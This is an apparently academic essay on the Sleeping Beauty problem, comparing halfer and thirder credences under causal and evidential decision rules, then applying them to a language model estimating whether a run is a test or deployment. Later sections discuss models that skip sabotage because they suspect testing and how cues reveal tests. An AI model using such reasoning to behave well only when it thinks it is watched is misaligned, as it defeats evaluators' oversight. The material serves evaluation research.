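Suppose researchers offer Beauty a ticket at each waking that costs *q* and pays 1 if the coin landed heads, and they settle every ticket she buys. A causal agent weighs a gain of 1 − *q* on heads against a loss of *q* on tails. An evidential agent weighs the same gain against a loss of 2*q*, because if she buys now, she expects to buy at both wakings on tails. Each agent's price is the value of *q* at which her expected gain equals her expected loss.

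| | Credence in heads | Balance of gain and loss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | ⅓(1 − *q*) = ⅔*q* | 1/3 |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | ½(1 − *q*) = ½*q* | 1/2 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 | ½(1 − *q*) = ½ × 2*q* | 1/3 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 | ⅓(1 − *q*) = ⅔ × 2*q* | 1/5 |

Now suppose the researchers draw one of Beauty's wakings at random and settle only the ticket from that waking. They tell her about the draw in advance but not which waking they drew. On heads there is only one waking, so her ticket always counts. On tails it counts with probability 1/2, so a causal agent's expected loss is ½*q*. An evidential agent assumes that she buys at both wakings, so exactly one of her tickets counts and she loses *q*.

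| | Credence in heads | Balance of gain and loss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | ⅓(1 − *q*) = ⅔ × ½*q* | 1/2 |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | ½(1 − *q*) = ½ × ½*q* | 2/3 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 | ½(1 − *q*) = ½*q* | 1/2 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 | ⅓(1 − *q*) = ⅔*q* | 1/3 |

Every price changes between the two tables, but the agents' credences stay the same. The causal agents' prices match their credences when the researchers settle every ticket, and the evidential agents' prices match theirs when the researchers settle only one. An evaluator would therefore have to know an agent's decision rule before choosing a payout rule that makes its price equal its credence.

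Changing the payout rule can separate an agent who takes account of it from one who names the same price regardless. The causal halfer and the evidential thirder can still be told apart from each other and from the other two agents. But the causal thirder and the evidential halfer name the same price in both tables, even though they disagree about the coin. The second price adds no information about which of the four an agent is, because the new payout rule doubles the odds for all of them. For example, the causal thirder's odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, and the causal halfer's rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

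The difficulty grows if the evaluator allows for credences other than 1/2 and 1/3. When every ticket is settled, a price of 1/2 could come from a causal agent with a credence of 1/2 or an evidential agent with a credence of 2/3, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 2 × 1/2. Likewise, any price strictly between 0 and 1 fits one credence for a causal agent and a different credence for an evidential agent.

The same thing happens with a bet about testing. In the earlier example, a developer uses a request once in deployment if a coin lands heads, or in two separate tests if it lands tails, so the claim "This run is a test" is true exactly when the coin landed tails. If the developer settles a ticket on this claim in every run, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer each pay 2/3, the causal halfer pays 1/2 and the evidential thirder pays 4/5. A model that pays 2/3 could therefore have a credence of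 either 2/3 or 1/2 that it is in a test.

Replacing the bookmaker with the Brier score does not help. Suppose that Beauty reports a probability *r* for heads and pays a penalty at each waking. An evidential halfer expects a total penalty of

½(1 − *r*)² + ½ × 2*r*²,

which is smallest when *r* is 1/3. She reports 1/3 although she believes 1/2. Under either payout rule, each of the four agents reports exactly the number that she would name as a price, because the same factors multiply the penalties and the stakes.

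### Why two of the agents always match

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proves that the match between causal thirders and evidential halfers extends beyond this coin case. Let *W* be a possible outcome, such as heads, and let *P*(*W*) be the probability the agent gives it before counting wakings. Let *N*(*W*) be the number of wakings in that outcome, and let *X*(*W*) be her net payoff there from a single bet.

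A thirder's credence in an outcome is proportional to *P*(*W*) × *N*(*W*), since she gives extra weight to outcomes with more wakings. If she is a causal decision theorist, she multiplies this by *X*(*W*), the result of the one bet in front of her. A halfer's credence is simply *P*(*W*). If she is an evidential decision theorist, she expects to accept the bet at every waking, so she multiplies her credence by *N*(*W*) × *X*(*W*). Both agents therefore accept a bet exactly when the sum over all outcomes of

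*P*(*W*) × *N*(*W*) × *X*(*W*)

is above zero. The causal thirder counts the wakings in her credence, and the evidential halfer counts them in her winnings and losses. Nothing in their choices reveals where the factor came from.

The result also holds under the second payout rule. For a Beauty who always buys, let *a* be the average number of tickets that the researchers settle if the coin lands heads, and *b* the average number if it lands tails. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both pay *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 1/3 when *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, and 1/2 when both are 1. Settling only Monday's ticket, or one ticket in ten, would change *a* or *b*, but the two agents would still pay the same price as each other.

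Briggs also proves that both agents are safe from Dutch books. For the proof, Briggs imagines another agent who bets only once per experiment, with stakes multiplied by the number of wakings she can expect. Paul Teller had already proved that conditionalization protects such an agent, and Briggs shows that any Dutch book against the original agent would yield one against the one who bets once.

A bookmaker can make an evidential thirder lose money however the coin lands. She will buy or sell a ticket on heads for 1/5 of its payout, so Bovens and Rabinowicz have a bookmaker buy one from her for 10 at each waking, which means she must pay 50 if the coin lands heads. On Sunday he also sells her a ticket that costs 30 and pays 60 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she gains 30 on the Sunday ticket and loses 40 on Monday, a net loss of 10. If it lands tails, she loses 30 on the Sunday ticket and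 gains 10 on each of the next two days, which is also a net loss of 10.

Hitchcock's reasoning therefore supports a credence of 1/3 only for causal agents. An evidential agent who wants a safe price of 1/3 needs a credence of 1/2. Briggs accepts this and concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Briggs defends letting a theory of choice settle what one should believe about a coin by pointing out that the standard arguments for obeying the laws of probability also appeal to practical matters such as sure losses. Bradley and Leitgeb would resist that step, since they deny that a safe price must reflect a correct belief.

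The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to bet the same way at all wakings she cannot tell apart. It also assumes that her choice is no evidence about the coin and that accepting a bet brings her only its stated winnings or losses. These are reasonable assumptions about Beauty. Conitzer points out that the proof also assumes she has the same information each time she wakes.

A small detail can make that last assumption false. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a die. If it comes up odd, he shows Beauty red paper on Monday and, if she wakes, blue paper on Tuesday. If it comes up even, he reverses the colours. If she wakes and sees red, heads with an even roll is impossible, because she would have seen blue on Monday and slept through Tuesday. Three of the four combinations of coin and roll remain, and only one includes heads. On the usual statement of the view, even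 a halfer now has a credence of 1/3 in heads, although the colour seems to have nothing to do with the coin.

Briggs counts this instability against halfers. It also breaks the match between price and decision rule. Suppose Beauty is an evidential halfer who takes buying a ticket when she sees red as a sign that she would also buy one when she sees blue. Her credence in heads is now 1/3, but she still expects to buy twice on tails, so her price falls from 1/3 to 1/5. This makes her vulnerable to the Dutch book against evidential thirders.

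### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer turns this weakness into an argument against evidential decision theory, using a case in which halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of the earlier waking. A fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", determines her room on Tuesday. If it lands grey, the room is grey. If it lands opposite, the room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

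Suppose she wakes in a white room. The sequence of rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. These three sequences were equally likely at the start, and each contains two wakings, exactly one of them in a white room. Halfers and thirders should therefore both give each sequence 1/3. The second coin landed opposite in two of the three, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. By symmetry, it would be 2/3 in a black room too.

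In white and black rooms, but never in grey ones, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed opposite. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at ⅔ × 33 = 22 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys in the white room, she would also buy in the black one. If the coin landed opposite, she wakes in both and gains 9 twice. If it landed grey, she loses 24 once. She expects

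⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4,

so she buys.

To complete the Dutch book, the bookmaker sells her another ticket for 20 on Sunday. It pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Causal and evidential agents both accept it, since it is worth 21 to them.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Tickets in white and black rooms | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
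| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The evidential agent loses 2 in every case. On Sunday she could have calculated that always buying the second kind of ticket would lose her 3 on average, since ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. Buying it looks profitable in the white room because she counts only the black-room purchases that win, which happen when she wakes in both a white room and a black one. The black-room purchase that loses happens when she wakes in a black room and then a grey one, which she has ruled out by seeing white walls. The causal agent ignores black rooms and so avoids the error.

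The argument depends on the substantial assumption that what Beauty does in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one, even though she can tell the two apart. If she denied this link, she would count only the ticket in front of her. Her expected result would then be ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and she would refuse the ticket, as the causal agent does.

Conitzer defends the assumption with an everyday comparison. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to someone on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. The Dutch book needs only one version of Beauty's story in which the room's colour has no influence on her decisions, and we can suppose such a version just as easily as one in which colour matters, for example because separate parts of her brain make the decisions in white and black rooms.

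Beauty's choices in the two rooms need not be perfectly linked for her to buy. Ignoring the other room, buying the ticket loses her 2 on average. If she is sure to buy in the other room too, that adds ⅔ × 9 = 6 on average. She therefore buys if doing so raises her probability of buying in the other room by more than 2/6, or 1/3. Two runs of a language model with slightly different opening words could be linked strongly enough, but an evaluator could not assume this.

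Memory loss is not essential either. Conitzer also replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who cannot communicate. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black room. They share a bank account and both want to maximise its balance. If they are evidential decision theorists, they buy the tickets for the same reasons and lose the same 2. Conitzer is more cautious about calling the twins irrational, because it is less well established that a sure loss to a group shows a fault in its members. However, the twins want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

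An evaluator can use the coloured rooms to tell a causal thirder from an evidential halfer, which changing the payout rule cannot do. A causal thirder refuses the ticket at 24, while an evidential halfer buys it, provided she sees the link between the rooms. The evaluator could use that choice to identify an agent's decision rule, then use the rule to interpret her price in the original problem. Suppose she pays 1/3 there when the researchers settle every ticket. Her credence in heads is then 1/3 if she is causal and 1/2 if she is evidential.

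## The view that only the policy matters

More than two decades after Elga's paper, the dispute over Beauty's credence continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2, while *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) arrives at 1/3. Some philosophers think there is no correct self-locating credence for a bet to reveal. On this view, Beauty needs only a *policy*, a single rule for how to act at all the wakings she cannot tell apart, and the best policy depends on what she wants to maximise.

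### Credences that record what an agent cares about

Someone who wakes without an alarm does not know what time it is. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls this uncertainty only *superficially* self-locating, because it is about an ordinary fact, namely how long a certain person slept. A scientist who had studied her sleep could give a sensible probability that she woke at seven.

*Pure* self-locating uncertainty remains even when someone knows all the ordinary facts. In an example from Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location*, scientists make seven duplicates of a sleeping person, destroy the original body, and dye each duplicate's hair a different colour of the rainbow. Each duplicate wakes with the same memories and cannot yet see her hair. No process in the experiment assigned her to one body rather than another, so she cannot get a probability by studying such a process.

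Suppose someone offers each duplicate a bet on her own hair colour. If she wants the seven of them to win as much as possible in total, she should bet as if each colour had a probability of 1/7. But if she learns that the red-haired duplicate will die before she can spend her winnings, she may decide to ignore that duplicate's winnings. She should then bet as if red had a probability of 0 and every other colour 1/6. In general, if she gives the winnings of duplicate *i* a weight of *c*ᵢ, she should bet as if her credence in being that duplicate were

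*c*ᵢ ÷ (the sum of all the weights).

Once the agent has chosen the weights, no experiment could give her a reason to bet differently. By contrast, a gambler who has decided to maximise her winnings still has to throw a die many times to find out whether it is loaded. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, a pure self-locating credence is a "caring measure", a measure of how much the agent values the winnings of each person she might be.

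Adlam also questions Elga's rule of equal credence for situations that feel the same. Equal division can be wrong even for a die. Someone could divide its results into "one" and "not one" and give each a probability of 1/2, but repeated throws would show the error. The duplicates can't be checked this way, because testing which credences lead to true beliefs requires first deciding whose beliefs count, and that decision already determines the answer.

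This argument is less convincing than the one about betting. It shows that no physical probability underlies the credence, but a duplicate who felt certain for no reason that her hair was green would still seem to be making a mistake.

Sleeping Beauty is uncertain about both the coin and the day. How the coin landed is an ordinary fact, so her credence in heads can be right or wrong, and Adlam favours the double halfer's answer. She is free to choose only how to divide her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday. A model's uncertainty about whether this run is a test can also have two parts, since the model may be unsure both of its developer's habits and of which run it is in.

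### Choosing on Sunday for every waking

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, Beauty's goals, and the fact that she acts the same way every time she wakes. The calculation doesn't include self-locating credences. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own existence, not to the company.)

At each waking, researchers offer Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers what would happen if she always paid *x* for it. Tails counts double if she is raising money for a cause, because she adds up her winnings, but only once if she cares about how well her waking selves do on average. The result also depends on which group she averages over, as the last row shows.

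| What Beauty wants | Expected result of paying *x* each time | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| The most money for a cause | ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 2/3 |
| The best average over her wakings | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 1/2 |
| The best average over her wakings and ten other people | ½ × 2(1 − *x*)/12 − ½ × *x*/11 | 0.65 |

A causal thirder would pay 2/3 for this coupon and a causal halfer would pay 1/2. Here the same two prices come from people who may agree on every fact and differ only in what they want. Armstrong therefore thinks Hitchcock's Dutch book depends on a hidden assumption about how much Beauty's waking selves value one another. The assumption is natural when all the money goes into one bank account, since two losses of 10 then cost her 20. Averaging makes more sense if she spends her winnings before she goes back to sleep.

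One philosopher is sure, without any experiment, that the cosmos is the crowded one. Under the same method, he no longer has to claim that he knows the physics, because how he should bet depends on whose winnings he cares about. If he cares only about his own, he should stake no more on the crowded cosmos than he would win. If he cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he should be willing to stake enormously more than he himself would win, because a correct bet on the crowded cosmos pays off for a vast number of them.

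Armstrong also considers agents who are not exact copies. Suppose each waking Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes it worth 5p more to her. If she is raising money for a cause, both selves will still buy at any price below 2/3 and refuse at any price more than 5p above it. At those prices they can rely on acting alike, because believing they will do so leads both to make the same choice. At prices in between, they cannot rely on acting alike.

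A causal decision theorist may object that relying on linked choices in this way brings in evidential decision theory under another name. Armstrong answers that even a causal agent would want her future copies to choose this way. That is a good reason for Beauty to adopt the policy on Sunday, but it gives a causal Beauty who is already awake no reason to follow it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work in the opposite direction. They keep causal decision theory and look for self-locating beliefs that make it permit the policy that is best in advance. In one of their cases, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice without memory and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. For one pattern of similarity between the twins, Dorothea can treat Theodora as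 running three simulations of her at each waking, so she gives herself only a 1/7 probability of being the real Dorothea. The story contains no simulations, so the 1/7 describes how the twins' choices are connected and gives little information about where Dorothea is. Cooper and colleagues also show that no reasonable set of beliefs will always work if a tiny change in one agent's policy can cause a sudden change in another's.

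### Maximising growth

Beauty might also want her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions of the experiment, the goal Abramowitz gives her. Suppose she can stake any share of her wealth on tails at even odds, with share *a* on Sunday and share *b* at each waking. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything every time. She then ends with eight times her starting wealth on tails and nothing on heads, an average of four times. But if she keeps repeating the experiment, she will eventually lose everything.

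To find the policy with the fastest growth, Abramowitz considers two experiments, one with heads and one with tails. Together they multiply her wealth by

(1 − *a*)(1 + *a*) × (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)².

This is largest when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1/3, so she should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking. Over the two experiments, her wealth then grows by a factor of 2/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 1.19.

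A thirder would choose the same stake after waking. The calculation uses logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. On Sunday, Beauty gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2 and counts two waking bets on tails, so she maximises

½ log(1 − *b*) + ½ × 2 log(1 + *b*).

When she wakes, a thirder who considers only the bet in front of her maximises

⅓ log(1 − *b*) + ⅔ log(1 + *b*).

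The Sunday formula is one and a half times the waking formula, so the same *b* is best for both. A halfer who considers only the current bet gives both logarithms a weight of 1/2, so she stakes nothing. This departs from the plan she would have made on Sunday.

This agreement does not show that Beauty's credence is 1/3. An evidential halfer, who counts her bet twice on tails, also arrives at the Sunday formula when she wakes and stakes a third of her wealth. Similarly, in the table of four agents, she names the same price as the causal thirder. The example does show how much a goal can change behaviour, since Beauty's stake drops from all her wealth to a third of it while her beliefs stay the same.

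### The case for a separate credence

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, thinks that there are correct answers about Beauty's beliefs, but that thirders and halfers have been answering two different questions. One is how far her evidence supports heads when she wakes, and the answer is 1/3, for much the same reasons that Russell and Milano give. The other is how she should revise her Sunday beliefs to make the new ones as accurate as possible, and the answer is 1/2.

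Suppose that Beauty chooses on Sunday the credence *r* in heads with which she will wake, and that the Brier score measures how inaccurate it is. If the coin lands tails, she will have the same credence on both days. If she averages the two scores, her expected penalty is

½(1 − *r*)² + ½*r*²,

which is smallest at 1/2. If she adds them, the last term doubles and the best credence is 1/3. Armstrong's Beauty faced the same choice between averages and totals, and her goals decided it. Schwarz argues that rationality decides it here, in favour of averaging.

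His example is Fred, who lives on a planet with two moons. While he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on one moon. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second copy on the other moon. If Fred added the scores, he would plan to wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although he expects to learn nothing surprising. If accuracy scores are positive numbers, adding them also implies that splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs can be better than remaining one person with very accurate ones.

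Schwarz accepts that a bookmaker can exploit a causal halfer, and blames her memory loss. He shows that a causal thirder can also be made to lose for certain. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins her 8 on heads and loses her 7 on tails. At each waking she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads, saying it costs her 9. If it landed tails, she gains 6 in total, but only if she says it on both days. If she is sure that she says it at the other waking, she expects to gain ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 9 = 1 from saying it now, so she says it. She then loses 1 whether the coin landed heads (8 − 9) or tails (6 − 7). Briggs's proof that causal thirders are safe does not cover this deal, because what Beauty gains by accepting it at one waking depends on what she does at the other.

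In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), Schwarz also applies the idea to a case of pure self-locating uncertainty. A person spends a week building an exact duplicate of their own brain in a vat, then switches it on. On common assumptions, their evidence no longer favours being the person over being the brain. Schwarz holds that they should remain confident that they are the person, because they were confident at the start of the week and everything since has gone as expected. The duplicate will be just as confident and will be wrong. If Schwarz is right, earlier beliefs can constrain a credence that Adlam regards as free.

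All this depends on whether a person's past beliefs should constrain her present ones. Schwarz says in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if they should, and that 1/3 follows if they shouldn't. In *Dynamic rationality*, he doubts that he has convinced anyone of his general rule for updating self-locating beliefs. A language model has no obvious equivalent of Beauty's Sunday evening, unless its training counts as one, so the argument for 1/2 applies to it less clearly than the argument from present evidence does.

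### How far good choices can guide belief

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives a different reason to distinguish belief from policy ("de se" means self-locating). In one game, Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of earlier awakenings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 in total if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. The game involves no coin toss, so nobody disputes her credences.

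Suppose she is a causal decision theorist and is sure she makes the same choice at both of the other wakings. If she presses Left at both, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing it now raises her total from $0 to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have given her $200.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. If it lands heads, which has a 99% probability, she plays this game. If it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. If her credences are correct, she still presses Right and earns $99 on average. If she had the probabilities backwards, she would press Left every time and earn 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201 on average. Her false belief would make her about twice as much money, so the best-paying belief is not always the correct one. Adlam can accept this, because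 how a coin landed is an ordinary fact.

The trouble arises because the value of one choice depends on the others. Conitzer also considers *additive games*, in which each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect the other wakings. He proves that a causal thirder always earns the highest expected total in these games, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. Suppose Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. A causal halfer compares ½ × 3 with ½ × 2 and presses Left, earning 1.5 on average. She would have averaged 2 by pressing Right every time.

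Conitzer counts this in favour of thirders but does not think it settles the matter. A halfer can reply that, once awake, she no longer has to care about the total she would have wanted in advance. To avoid that dispute, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few moments. Her choices should then match her beliefs, but he suspects that we could learn little from such a restricted example that we could not learn by arguing about the probabilities directly.

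Adlam thinks that people who keep credence separate from goals present a choice of goals as a discovery. For example, some argue that we are probably living in a computer simulation because simulated people outnumber real ones. Adlam would conclude only that someone who cares equally about all her exact duplicates should have a high credence in being simulated. Someone who keeps credence separate would object that goals should not affect belief. A duplicate who stops caring about the one with red hair has learned nothing about her own hair, and may still be surprised to see in a mirror that it is red.

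### Reporting a policy

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents should base their choices on the payoff they could expect before the game began, not on what they expect partway through. A developer is well placed to apply this standard because it trains a model before any of the runs take place, much as Beauty would choose on Sunday for her later selves.

An evaluator who takes this view reports what the model does and on what terms. For example, the evaluator might report that the model paid up to 0.67 for a ticket on "this run is a test" when every ticket was settled, and up to 0.5 when one ticket drawn at random was settled. Anyone who wants to infer a credence from these prices has to explain why they differ, but both are accurate descriptions of the model's policy. The report should also give the currency, the wording of the offer, and what the evaluator told the model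 about other runs and about who keeps the winnings, since Armstrong's prices depend on such things.

On this view, an evaluator cannot tell from a price of 0.67 whether a model that passed up a hundred chances to commit sabotage did so because it thought it was probably in a test. To find out how the model would act elsewhere, the evaluator has to study its policy on sabotage directly, by varying how much a run looks like a test and what the model stands to gain. The evaluator can still ask what the model believes about ordinary facts, such as how often its developer uses a given request in tests, but should not report that the model is 67% sure it is being tested.

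## How guessing about a test differs from guessing about a coin

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a single coin toss applies to every waking in an experiment, so Beauty's bets on heads all win or all lose. A language model's bet that it is being tested can win in one run and lose in the next, because most developers both test a model and deploy it. The rest of the problem fits a language model well. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) suggests replacing Beauty with identical AIs in virtual cells, since researchers could control exactly what each one observes and erase its memory completely.

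Halfers and thirders disagree about such a ticket only if the number of runs is uncertain. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show why.

### When the number of runs is fixed

Suppose a developer will certainly carry out 10 tests and 90 deployed runs. All 100 runs look alike, and the model knows these numbers. A halfer and a thirder both divide their credence equally among the 100 runs, so each has a credence of 10/100 = 0.10 that the current run is a test.

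The two views still agree when the number of tests is uncertain but the total number of runs is known. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 10 or 30 of the 100 runs are tests. Both views give a credence of ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.20 that a given run is a test. Barlow proves more generally that the two views give the same credences whenever every possible outcome contains the same number of observers.

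The decision rule makes no difference here either. In the first example, a causal agent pays up to 0.10 because that is her credence. An evidential agent expects to buy a ticket in all 100 runs, which would cost her 100*q* and bring in 10, so she also pays up to 0.10. If the evaluator settles only one ticket drawn at random, it comes from a test one time in ten, and the price is still 0.10. An evaluator could therefore read the credence from the price if the model values its winnings equally in every run.

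### When release is uncertain

Developers do not release every model they test. Suppose a developer always tests a model once and then, with probability 1/2, releases it for nine deployed runs. Again, the model cannot tell the runs apart.

A thirder gives more weight to an outcome with more runs. Her credence that this run is the test is the expected number of tests divided by the expected number of runs:

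1 ÷ (1 + ½ × 9) = 2/11, or about 0.18.

A halfer keeps her credence in release at 1/2. If there is no release, this run must be the test, and if there is one, it is the test with probability 1/10. Her credence is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10 = 0.55.

The gap grows with the size of the deployment. If a release led to a million deployed runs instead of nine, the thirder's credence would fall to about two in a million, while the halfer's would stay just above 1/2.

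Both answers have odd consequences, as they do in the coin case. The thirder is 10/11 sure that the developer releases the model, although she knows that the developer gives release an even chance. If someone tells Lewis's halfer that this run is the test, her credence in no release rises from 1/2 to 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 10/11, while the tester, who has the same information, still puts it at 1/2. Barlow proposes the principle that two observers who have shared all their information should agree about ordinary facts. Together with equal credence for runs that look alike, this principle leads to the thirder's answer.

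A double halfer would agree with the tester. But under the usual definition of conditional probability, she could keep her credence at 1/2 after learning that this is the test only if she was already certain that this was the test. Double halfers therefore have to change the definition, and Barlow argues that their replacements have bad mathematical properties.

The disagreement almost disappears if there are many independent releases. Suppose 1,000 projects each follow this plan and the model cannot tell which one it belongs to. There will be 1,000 tests and close to 4,500 deployed runs. The total number of runs hardly varies, so the halfer's credence in being tested is also about 0.18. Barlow proves a similar result for a cosmos of many universes.

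Now suppose the model learns which project it belongs to. A thirder's credence is still 0.18. A halfer's credence remains about 0.18 if she first considered the runs of all 1,000 projects as ones she might be in, but it is 0.55 if she only ever considered the runs of her own project. A halfer therefore needs a rule for which runs to count, and the choice of rule can triple her credence.

### What the ticket is worth

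Suppose that in every run the evaluator offers a ticket that costs *q* and pays 1 if the run is the test. Consider first an agent that chooses, before any of the runs, the policy with the best expected total. If the evaluator settles every ticket, always buying gains 1 − *q* in the test and, with probability 1/2, loses *q* in each of nine deployed runs. The expected total is

(1 − *q*) − ½ × 9*q* = 1 − 5.5*q*,

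so the agent pays up to 2/11.

If the evaluator instead settles one ticket drawn at random from the runs that take place, it must be the test's ticket when there is no release. When there is one, it is the test's ticket one time in ten. The expected total is now

½(1 − *q*) + ½(1/10 − *q*) = 0.55 − *q*,

so the agent pays up to 0.55. These prices are the same as the thirder's and halfer's credences, although the calculation uses no credence about which run the agent is in.

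When the evaluator settles every ticket, a causal halfer compares a gain of 0.55 × (1 − *q*) with a loss of 0.45*q*, so it will pay up to 0.55 for a ticket. The table gives the prices for all four kinds of agent from the coin example and for the agent who chooses a policy in advance.

| | Credence that this is the test | Price if every ticket counts | Price if one random ticket counts |
|---|---|---|---|
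| Best policy in advance | not needed | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Causal thirder | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Evidential halfer | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Causal halfer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Evidential thirder | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

As with the coin, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer name the same prices despite having different credences. A price of 0.55 is also ambiguous if the evaluator is unsure how the model understood the offer. A causal halfer who thinks every ticket counts would pay 0.55, and so would a causal thirder who thinks only one counts.

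The bets are also harder to interpret if the evaluator does not know how likely the model thinks release is. A causal halfer who gives release a probability of 1/2 pays 0.55 under one payout rule and 0.92 under the other. An evidential halfer who gives release a probability of 1/11 pays the same two prices, but her credence that this is the test is 0.92. The evaluator can reduce this ambiguity by telling the model the probability of release, or by asking about it separately, since whether a developer releases a model is an ordinary fact.

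### A tested model as a forgetful player

Game theorists represent a decision problem as a tree that branches wherever the player makes a choice or a chance event occurs. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that the player cannot tell apart, so she must follow the same rule at all of them. A player with imperfect recall may forget a particular choice, like the footballer in *Imperfect-Recall Games* who picks a side for a penalty before the whistle and has forgotten it when she kicks. Beauty has a more severe form called *absentmindedness*, in which she can pass through the same information set more than once without knowing whether she has been there before.

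Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to AI in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They treat the many copies of a program that users start, and any copies run in a simulation, as a single player who forgets everything between runs.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a simple model of an evaluation. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI, looks at the result and decides whether to release it. If the AI is released, a second copy acts in the real world. When the two situations look the same, the second copy is like a player who cannot remember whether the test has already happened. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) assumes, like the worked examples here, that the agent knows the structure of the game but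 not its place in it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes more elaborate "simulation problems" in a set of benchmarks for algorithms. In these problems, chance decides how many times the simulator tests the agent, and there may be several kinds of test, each resembling one kind of real situation.

In such a tree, the thirder's credence in being at a point is the probability of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to its information set. In the example of uncertain release, the player always reaches the test and reaches each of the nine deployed runs with probability 1/2. The expected number of visits is therefore 1 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.5, so the thirder's credence in being at the test is 1/5.5 = 2/11. The double halfer instead compares the probabilities of whole paths through the tree, regardless of how many visits each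 path contains.

The 2023 paper pairs thirding with causal decision theory and double halving with evidential decision theory, much as Briggs does. If a policy is the best one to choose in advance, neither a causal thirder nor an evidential double halfer would want to depart from it partway through. But a causal thirder can also be willing to stick with a policy that isn't the best, as in Conitzer's game of pressing Left or Right at three wakings. Tickets avoid this problem because each purchase adds its own gain or loss to the total.

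If a player can visit each information set at most once, halfers and thirders agree, and so do causal and evidential agents. An evaluator could arrange this by tossing a coin to choose between one test and one deployed run. Every agent described here would then pay 1/2 for the ticket.

Beauty cannot affect how the coin lands, but a model may influence how many runs there are, because a developer may decide on release after looking at what the model did in the test. If the model's policy leads to release with probability *r*, the thirder's credence that it is being tested in the nine-run example is 1/(1 + 9*r*). This is 0.10 if release is certain and 1 if it never happens. If the model's bets affected release, buying a ticket could change the probability that the ticket wins, so the evaluator should make sure that the bets have no such effect and tell the model so.

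### Cues and base rates

Real runs seldom look exactly alike. A *cue* is anything in a run that is more common in tests than in deployment, or less common. By Bayes' rule, a model that notices a cue should update its odds as follows:

odds of a test after the cue = odds before × P(cue, given a test) ÷ P(cue, given deployment).

Before the cue, the odds that a run is a test depend on the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are tests. With 10 tests and 90 deployed runs, the odds are 1 to 9.

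A measurement at OpenAI suggests how strong cues can be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify finished conversations as tests or real use. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests. A traditional test was therefore about 18 times as likely as a real conversation to be classified as a test.

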